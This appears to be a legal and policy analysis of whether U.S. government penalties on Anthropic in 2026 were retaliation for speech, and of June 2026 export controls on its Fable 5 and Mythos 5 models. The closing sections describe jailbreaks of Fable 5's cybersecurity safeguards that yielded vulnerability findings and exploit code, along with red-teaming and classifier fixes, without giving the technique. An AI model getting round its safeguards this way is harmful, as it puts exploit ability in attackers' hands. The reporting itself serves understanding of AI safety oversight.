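The decision in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) was much more favorable to the government. As a candidate, Donald Trump had called for "a total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States." As president, he restricted entry from several countries, most with Muslim majorities, because, he said, they did not share enough information for the United States to vet travelers.

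The Court upheld the restrictions by five votes to four. The majority considered Trump's statements but asked only whether the policy could reasonably be explained by something other than hostility to Muslims. The majority found that it could, since several agencies had reviewed vetting practices worldwide and the administration had removed some Muslim-majority countries from earlier versions. In dissent, Sotomayor argued that a reasonable observer would conclude that hostility drove the policy.

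The retaliation test and the *Hawaii* test can produce opposite results on the same evidence. A judge applying the retaliation test asks what actually motivated the official, while under the *Hawaii* test a plausible explanation is enough, even if the judge doubts it was the main reason. But *Hawaii* was about foreigners seeking to enter the country, an area in which courts have long given presidents unusual freedom, so it is a weaker precedent for a penalty on an American company.

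### Xiaomi and a two-page memorandum

On January 14, 2021, six days before Trump's first term ended, the Pentagon put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". The listing would have required Americans to stop investing in the company, which lost about $10 billion in market value within five weeks. In March, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the restrictions in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021).

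The Pentagon's explanation was a two-page memorandum that misquoted the statute. It cited Xiaomi's investment in AI and 5G wireless technology, and an award its chief executive had received for building "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics." Judge Contreras noted that rival phone makers used the same technologies, and that earlier winners of the award included the makers of infant formula and a well-known chili sauce. The government's lawyer could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state.

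Contreras accepted that he owed the Pentagon extra deference on national security, but found that it had not connected its facts to its conclusion and that Xiaomi did not meet the statutory definition. He was also "somewhat skeptical that weighty national security interests are actually implicated here", partly because the Pentagon had not used its listing power for almost twenty years before making a flurry of designations at the end of Trump's term.

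The Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from its list in May 2021, under President Biden, according to *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021), an alert by the law firm Wiley. But Contreras did not find that the Pentagon had acted for political reasons. He ruled on administrative law, under which a decision can be unlawful because the evidence for it is thin, whatever the motive. The timing of Xiaomi's listing is also less suspicious given that the Pentagon had listed 35 other companies in 2020 and kept listing Chinese companies under a successor law after Biden took office.

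### TikTok and two reasons for one law

In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or see it banned in the United States. The government gave two reasons: China could obtain the personal data of 170 million American users, and it could secretly change which videos they saw. TikTok argued that the second reason was about the content of speech and tainted the whole law.

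The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) upheld the law without deciding how to treat mixed reasons in general. The justices instead asked whether Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone, a test that TikTok had proposed and that is much like the last step of *Mt. Healthy*. They concluded that it would have, because a House report dealt mostly with data, no legislator seemed to dispute the risk, and both parties had supported the law by wide margins (352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate).

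TikTok also complained that Congress had singled it out. *In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws* (McBrien, 2025) agrees that TikTok was far from the only company misusing Americans' data. The Court answered that the government may deal with a problem one part at a time, and that TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control set it apart. The government needed only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, not proof that China had already used the data.

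This was generous to the government, but the Court called its holding narrow and said a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. The motives of hundreds of legislators who voted after years of investigation are also easier to trust than those of one official who acts within days. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but seriously doubted that the law was neutral about content.

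### The orders against law firms

In March and April 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms. In his order against Perkins Coie, he complained about its work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and in his order against Jenner & Block, he complained that it had employed a prosecutor who helped investigate him. He directed agencies to suspend the security clearances of the firms' lawyers, limit their access to federal buildings, and require government contractors to disclose any business with the firms.

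Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey all sued and won in district court. The first three judges to rule were appointed by presidents from both parties, according to The Hill's *Law firms targeted by Trump are on a winning streak against him*. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the targets as firms that "did not bow to the current presidential administration's political orthodoxy."

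The judges hardly needed to infer a motive, because the orders themselves criticized the firms' clients and lawyers. The penalties were also poorly suited to addressing a security risk. An agency can suspend the clearance of a lawyer who can't be trusted with secrets, but learning which law firm handles a catering contractor's leases gives it no protection.

*Will the Big Cowering Law Firms Now Stand Up to Trump*, by the blogger Michaels (2026), reports that nine other firms made deals promising $940 million in free legal work. One of them, Paul Weiss, had been the target of a similar order, which Trump then withdrew. Its chairman told staff that clients had said they wanted to stay with the firm but could not. The government appealed its four losses, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) reports that firms that had sued cite the Paul Weiss deal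 in their briefs defending the rulings. The deal weakens the security argument, because free legal work would not make an untrustworthy lawyer safe with secrets.

The government's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit on March 2, 2026, that they would drop the appeals, then changed their minds within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. At oral argument on May 14, they claimed that no court may review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, whatever the reason. Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026) reports that they applied this even to revocations based on race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

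That claim is extreme, but it builds on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that an outside review board could not review the substance of a clearance decision. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* considers the clearances one of the government's best chances on appeal. If the D.C. Circuit accepts the claim, a president could use clearances to punish speech, and no court could stop him even if it had proof of his motive. The appeals were still pending in early November, according to Michaels.

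### Signs of a political motive

No court has adopted a general checklist, but judges in these cases relied on similar kinds of evidence. Each kind can mislead.

| Sign | Suggests politics | Suggests security | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The penalty closely follows criticism | It closely follows new evidence of danger | A public quarrel can also reveal a real danger |
| Fit between penalty and danger | The penalty covers activities that pose no danger | It stops where the danger stops | Officials facing an uncertain threat may act broadly to be safe |
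| Similar companies | Others pose the same danger and go unpunished | The target differs in a way that matters | The government may start with one company, and no two are exactly alike |
| When officials wrote down their reasons | After they announced the decision | Before, with evidence from people who had no stake in it | Real emergencies leave little time for writing, and officials can prepare a false reason in advance |
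| What officials said | They attacked the target's opinions | They described a specific danger | Officials may insult a company they also have good reason to exclude, and careful ones hide their motives |
| What would end the penalty | Silence, or a concession unrelated to the danger | A change that removes the danger | Governments also settle sound cases to save time or gain something else |

Several of these signs can have the same cause. An official in a hurry may announce a decision before anyone has written down the reasons, make the penalty too broad, and forget to check whether other companies pose the same danger. A judge who counted these as three separate pieces of evidence of a political motive would be too confident, because haste might explain all three.

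Haste explains the last two signs less well. A rushed official has no particular reason to mention a company's opinions, or to offer to lift a security penalty in return for something that leaves the danger in place. The offer is usually the better evidence of the two, because it shows what the official was willing to accept. But a judge has to look closely at what the official asked for. If the official wanted the company to change the practice he considered dangerous, the offer is consistent with a real security concern, even if the company had also defended that practice in public.

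## Whether the February ban was punishment for speech

Officials were openly hostile to Anthropic in February 2026, and the Pentagon counted the company's press statements against it in a risk memorandum. But Anthropic had also just refused a contract term that the Pentagon wanted. Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly, while the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had acted only on the refusal. The evidence of retaliation is strongest for the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic, and weakest for the Pentagon's decision to end its own use of Claude.

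### Anthropic and the Trump administration before 2026

Before the 2024 election Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris and described Donald Trump as a "feudal warlord", according to the Wall Street Journal. In January 2025 he opposed Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. He also called Stargate, a data center project that Trump had announced with OpenAI, "chaotic".

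Anthropic then hired several people who had worked on Biden's AI policy. They included Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser; Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council; and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute. Semafor reported in May 2025 that Trump officials criticized these hires.

The main policy fight was over a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which House Republicans had added to Trump's tax and spending bill. Anthropic lobbied against the ban, and in June Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, so by then Anthropic's position was hardly partisan. But David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, still saw the company as an opponent, and in October he accused it of regulatory capture. According to the Journal, he also held it against Amodei that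 he had attended the World Economic Forum instead of Trump's inauguration. Amodei publicly disputed the administration's claims about Anthropic that month, and in December he met officials and senators to try to repair relations.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, with exceptions allowed for national security systems. The order does not name Anthropic, though the Journal reported that officials close to Sacks looked into whether Claude was "woke". Also in July, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its agreement worth up to $200 million. Agencies kept buying from the company even though White House officials disliked its politics.

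The usage policy gradually became part of the political quarrel. Semafor reported in September that Anthropic's limits on surveillance had caused friction over work for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the military would use Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, he attacked "woke AI". Semafor reported that he meant Anthropic. Officials had begun to treat the company's contract terms as a sign of its ideology, so it is hard to tell whether the February ban was a reaction to the terms or to the ideology.

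### Political donations

Leaders of rival companies had spent a lot of money supporting Trump. Musk spent more than $250 million on his 2024 campaign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million to the inauguration fund, as did Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. In February 2026, two weeks before the ban, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates from both parties who favor AI regulation.

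In a memo to Anthropic employees on February 27, Amodei concluded that the Pentagon disfavored the company because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines.

The donations are weak evidence of why the government acted. By most reports, the companies whose leaders donated also accepted the Pentagon's terms, so comparing them with Anthropic can't show whether the money or the terms mattered. Amodei's memo is evidence of what he believed, but he had no access to the officials' deliberations. Lin did not rely on the donations when she found retaliation.

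### The March injunction

Lin first ruled on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. At that stage Anthropic only had to show that it would probably win and would suffer lasting harm in the meantime. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* quotes her conclusion that punishing the company for "bringing public scrutiny to the government's contracting position" was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

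The government's own argument helped Lin reach her conclusion. According to Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026), a government lawyer told her that Anthropic had shown it might be subversive by questioning uses of its technology, raising concerns and criticizing the government to reporters. The lawyer was trying to explain why the company might commit sabotage, but the First Amendment protects those comments to reporters. Lin called it "Orwellian" to treat disagreement with the government as a sign of a potential saboteur.

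Lin (2026) blocked the penalties. Her order, which took effect a week later, restored the situation as it stood on February 27, before the two social media posts, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by any lawful means.

Over the next four months the government had to produce the documents behind its decision. At a hearing on July 30, Lin said the record had "gotten worse for the government", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She made her ruling final on August 27.

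### What officials wrote

Most of Lin's evidence about motive came from the officials' own statements, including remarks that described no danger in Claude. In the post announcing the ban, Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". An hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and said the military would move to "a better and more patriotic service."

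Both men also accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Her reading is plausible for Hegseth, who used the word in the same sentence as "sanctimonious rhetoric". It fits Trump's post less well, because his complaint that Anthropic wanted to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" was an objection to the contract.

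Lin also inferred that Hegseth wanted to make a public example of a critic, because he announced the penalty on social media before anyone had made the required findings. This point is weaker, because the Trump administration announces many decisions that way.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, was more explicit in his March 2 memorandum. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW", had used the negotiations "for Anthropic's own public relations", and had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He gave these as reasons for distrusting Anthropic and rating it a greater risk. In doing so, he came close to admitting that the company's speech affected the decision.

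Lin went further and called the press dispute the principal reason for the designation. That probably overstates its place in the memorandum, because the complaint about the press and public relations was only one of four developments that Michael said had raised the risk.

### Dealings that did not fit a fear of sabotage

Lin also compared the government's stated fear with how it treated Anthropic. On February 24 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. An official who suspected a company of planting hidden flaws in its software would have little reason to force it to supply more of that software. The threat makes sense if Hegseth thought the military needed Claude and resented the restrictions.

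On March 4, two days after calling Anthropic "a hostile party", Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin rightly thought the email was hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum. But the email also supports the government's argument about motive. Government lawyers said the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic went public if the dispute "were really about speech".

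Lin answered that Michael and Amodei were approaching an agreement in private while Hegseth was publicly making an example of the company. She thought the Pentagon might well have made a quiet deal once the punishment was over.

The record also fits the simpler explanation that Hegseth used the designation as leverage to get the clause he wanted. That would explain the deadline, the severity of the threatened penalty and why Michael kept sending drafts afterward. Using the designation this way would not necessarily be retaliation for speech. But gaining leverage in a contract dispute is not a security reason, and neither supply chain statute mentions it as a ground for exclusion.

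The government's interest in Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April, is further evidence that officials did not fear sabotage. Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on sensitive projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

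Officials' dealings with Anthropic over Mythos are weaker evidence of what they thought in February. By April they had a new reason to work with the company, because the model could help protect government networks, and they may have accepted a risk they still thought was real.

### How Lin applied the retaliation test

The government first argued that the case involved only contract negotiations, not speech. Lin rejected this, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public employee union's bargaining with the government as speech on matters of great public concern. Amodei had told Hegseth in person, and then the public, why he thought two uses of AI were dangerous. In her view, the First Amendment protected both explanations, even though he gave them during a contract dispute.

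The government did not dispute that its penalties would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. Lin relied on the officials' words and the ban's timing as evidence of motive. The ban came the day after Amodei's public statement of February 26.

This shifted the burden to the government, which had to prove that it would have, and not just could have, imposed the same penalties if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking out. The government's lawyers said the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk."

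Lin did not believe the government's stated reasons. She noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a high-level clearance. She found no mention of distrust or a supply chain risk from before the dispute reached the press. The government cited an earlier email from Michael that mentioned trust, but Lin noted that he had been asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

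She also understood the government's lawyers to have conceded that the government would have banned Anthropic even if the company had signed, because their worry about secretly altered models did not depend on the contract. If so, the refusal to sign could not explain the ban.

This inference is open to challenge. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that accepting the clause would avoid the penalties, and nothing suggests he was bluffing. The government could also argue that signing would have earned a supplier enough trust to make secret changes seem unlikely. The lawyers' statement is better evidence that, by the time they reached court, they had replaced the original reason with a new one.

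Lin decided this without a trial because she thought no reasonable person could find for the government on the undisputed facts. Judges often leave questions of motive for trial, since the same documents may support more than one conclusion. Two appellate judges later drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events, which could help the government if it appeals, though they were reviewing a different designation.

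### Why the contractor test gave the same result

The government also asked Lin to use the more forgiving test for government contractors, which weighs a contractor's speech against the government's interest in getting work done. She held that the test did not apply because it covers decisions an ordinary customer might make, such as ending a contract or refusing to award one. The February orders also stopped other companies from dealing with Anthropic, and the government's lawyer conceded that the test does not cover such actions.

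She applied the test anyway. She gave Anthropic's speech heavy weight because Amodei was discussing how governments should use AI, not just the terms of one contract. She weighed that speech against the government's claimed interest in protecting military systems from a supplier it no longer trusted.

Lin accepted that national security is an important interest but found that most of the penalties did little to serve it. A hidden flaw in a military version of Claude was no reason to keep a commercial version out of agencies with no security role, and a supplier's use of Claude in its private business did not matter to the military. Under the contractor test, the government's interest must justify its actions, so the breadth of the ban weakened its case here too.

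The government's best precedent was a 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling, *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, which binds Lin. A union had challenged an executive order as retaliation, citing hostile remarks in talking points issued with it. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government because the order itself contained no such language and had a legitimate security basis. Lin distinguished the case on both points, noting on the first that Trump and Hegseth had put their insults in the orders themselves.

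At the July hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" an answer. She considered the question long settled, and wrote that national security is not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics."

### The D.C. Circuit's reading of the same events

The D.C. Circuit rejected the free speech claim in September, when it upheld the section 4713 designation. It ruled that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Clearinghouse summary of the case. In the First Amendment passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's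 advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but they could "discern no causal connection between the two."

Their main argument was that the Pentagon would have acted sooner if Amodei's advocacy had been the problem. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a large contract anyway. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his long essay in January 2026, and acted only after he had refused the clause for the last time.

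The judges gave little weight to Hegseth's "pungent statements", saying that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether executive action is lawful. They also noted that his post was largely about the clause. In it, he called Anthropic's conduct a textbook case of "how not to do business" with the government and repeated his demand for access to the company's models for every lawful purpose. The judges concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

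The timing argument works well against the idea that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its general views on AI safety. It works less well against Lin's theory that officials punished the company for publicly criticizing the Pentagon during the negotiations, because that criticism was recent. News of the dispute spread in January and February, Hegseth issued his threat on February 24, and he carried it out the day after Amodei's statement.

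The majority also had to address Michael's memorandum, which explicitly makes the complaint about the press. The passage Reason quotes from the majority opinion discusses Hegseth's post but not that complaint. This is the biggest gap in the majority's reasoning, because the memorandum supplied the factual basis for the designation under review. A court could fairly conclude that the press dispute mattered less than the refusal, but it is much harder to conclude that the dispute had no connection with the decision.

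Anthropic raises a similar objection in its rehearing petition, according to Bot Mutiny. The company says the majority overlooked the Pentagon's statements, including Hegseth's jibe about "defective altruism", a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with ties to AI safety. It also cites Lin's finding of direct evidence that Anthropic's speech motivated the parallel designation under section 3252.

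In April the same court had said that Anthropic "does not show that its speech has been chilled" during the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). That remark concerned the harm Anthropic would suffer while it waited for a ruling. It doesn't defeat the retaliation claim, because the test is whether the penalty would silence an ordinary speaker, and Anthropic has far more money and public attention than most speakers.

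The split may reflect the different penalties the two courts reviewed as well as the judges' politics. Lin reviewed a ban across the government and the private economy, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from Pentagon work, which is easier to explain as the result of a contract dispute. President Biden appointed Lin, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. Judge Karen Henderson, the Republican appointee who dissented, did not reach the First Amendment question.

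### Were officials hostile?

The officials behind the February ban objected to Anthropic's politics, its public criticism and its contract terms. The First Amendment clearly protects the politics and the criticism. Refusing a contract term is harder to classify because it is mainly a business decision, even when a company has moral reasons for it.

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that a company that refuses to take part in something it considers wrong is avoiding complicity, and that punishing it for refusing is not automatically punishment for speech. The post finds separate evidence that speech mattered, and treats the insults about "woke" politics and "sanctimonious rhetoric" as near-admissions that officials were angry about what Anthropic expressed.

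The insults are better evidence of anger than of what caused the ban. Sacks had been attacking Anthropic since at least October 2025, yet the Pentagon continued to use Claude. If political hostility alone had been enough, the ban should have come months earlier.

### Did the hostility cause the ban?

The treatment of other companies offers a rough comparison. OpenAI publicly opposed the designation of Anthropic but accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI and then agreed to amend it. Google quietly withdrew from a Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, and no penalty is publicly known. Anthropic both refused the Pentagon's terms and publicly criticized the Pentagon, and it was the only one of the three that the government banned.

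The OpenAI and Google cases suggest that neither criticism nor refusal always led to punishment, but they don't establish which mattered more for Anthropic. OpenAI's criticism was mild. Google had turned down a single project, whereas Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause, which Hegseth wanted in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The most useful comparison would be a company that rejected the clause without speaking out publicly, but no such company is publicly known.

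The February 24 meeting is the best evidence for the government. Hegseth tied the penalties to the clause alone, and three days later, after Amodei refused it, the government did almost exactly what Hegseth had threatened. Amodei's February 26 statement can't have caused a threat Hegseth made two days earlier, although the earlier press coverage could have.

Michael's memorandum is the best evidence for Anthropic because he wrote it to justify the designation and listed the company's public statements among his reasons. The most likely account is that the refusal triggered the penalties and that anger over the publicity made officials more willing to impose harsh ones. The retaliation test does not require speech to be the only or main cause. If that account is right, Anthropic meets its part of the test, and the outcome depends on what the government would have done without the speech.

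### Would the refusal have been enough?

The answer may differ for each penalty, although Lin considered them together, as the government agreed she should.

| Penalty | Would the refusal alone probably have led to it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own use of Claude | Yes | Hegseth had said the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars" |
| Keeping Claude out of other companies' Pentagon projects | Perhaps | The clause also covered contractors, but Michael cited the press dispute as well |
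| The ban at other agencies | Doubtful | Agencies cut off Claude on the president's order, without assessing the risk themselves |
| The ban on contractors' private business | Doubtful | The government offered no security reason for it |

Documents from civilian agencies show that State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", with the explanation "[p]er POTUS", meaning the president. The General Services Administration announced that it stood with Trump against "attempts to politicize" national security work. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The Pentagon's contract dispute gave these agencies no evident reason of their own to drop Anthropic.

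The government could reply that Hegseth had threatened a ban at every agency before the February 26 statement, as a penalty for refusing the clause. If so, even the broadest measures may have been a response to the refusal. This would weaken the First Amendment claim, but it would not make the measures lawful, because officials still need a statute that allows them to punish a company for rejecting a contract. Lin found that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' private business, so that part of the February orders would be invalid even if a higher court disagreed with her about speech.

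The free speech claim matters more for the section 4713 designation, which is still in force. Katsas and Rao found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and the designation, so they did not have to decide whether the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. If the full court finds that speech played a part, it will probably have to decide that. The February 24 ultimatum and the clause's coverage of contractors would help the Pentagon. But the government told Lin that only a loss of trust set Anthropic apart from other suppliers, so it would have to show that Anthropic's refusal caused that loss, rather than its public statements about the refusal.

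## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's newest models

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after officials heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He lifted the controls 18 days later. Officials had objected in February to the terms on which Anthropic sold Claude, but this time they said that a model was too dangerous. They had good reason to worry about what the underlying model could do, though the public evidence suggests that the flaw gave users little they could not get from other models. Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude.

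### Mythos before June

In April, Anthropic had limited its first Mythos model to organizations in Project Glasswing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the program began with 12 partners and soon added about 40 more companies, in consultation with US security agencies.

The next expansion damaged trust. Officials approved a list of 111 more organizations, then learned from Anthropic that it had added about 50 others, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarize. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The White House says it first threatened export controls over this case, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), while a source close to Anthropic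 says the AI company cut off access without any threat.

The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. This is relevant because the Post's story makes Amazon's later warning look less decisive.

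On June 2 the White House released an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes. Officials had told Anthropic that its next launch would be the first test of the order, according to Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*.

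### The launch and Amazon's report

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers that block answers to dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

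Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether the government had agreed to the launch. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a weaker claim from a source close to the company, that officials knew of the plan and did not object. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. It is unclear whether he meant before or after June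 9.

On June 10, a well-known jailbreaker claimed on X to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* linked the government's action to that post. Later accounts, including Anthropic's, point to a different jailbreak, which Amazon researchers had found and reported to Anthropic.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it on June 11, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy brought it up during a call about something else. But *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

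### June 12

Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles discussed the problem on Friday morning. The NSA had reviewed the findings and believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Officials then tried to reach Dario Amodei. They say Anthropic told them he was at a wellness retreat, which the company calls "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic says Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request. Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

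Amodei argued over three calls that the bypass was narrow. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties.

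The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so some of its engineers could no longer work on the models. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei had called Lutnick back after realizing the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

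### The return in two stages

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. The company believed it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, told it that the first changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, helped lead the negotiations. Amodei took a "hands-off role" that reduced friction, people familiar with the talks said in a report carried by Fortune (2026).

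On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5 stayed under the export controls until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale worldwide the next day.

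Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### The government's case

The government's case is stronger if the danger came from the model's abilities rather than the particular flaw. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so if those failed, anyone with an account might have had something close to Mythos 5. Even a small bypass was therefore a reason to worry, and on June 12 officials couldn't be sure how much further it went. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, which Anthropic denies.

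Officials also say they tried milder measures first. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, wrote that they had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic says the company never refused to fix anything. An article in Lawfare supports the officials' account, saying the company "blew them off". The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising Mythos as if it were a weapon (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

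This is a good argument for a pause of a few days while the government tested the model. It is a weaker argument for a 90-minute deadline without details, because a company can't fix a problem that nobody has described to it. Officials also complained that Anthropic knew someone might jailbreak Fable 5 and released it anyway. That complaint would apply to every public model, and Anthropic had openly acknowledged the risk at the launch.

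### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

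The company also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic, a party to the dispute, ran the tests itself. They show that the reported results were unremarkable, but not what a more persistent attacker might have obtained. Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, described only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the demonstration code, which the company acknowledged on June 30. Officials who had read Amazon's report could reasonably have found the first statement too dismissive.

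### What outside experts said

Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the order seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found. In her view, they had used Fable 5 for the kind of work defenders need from it.

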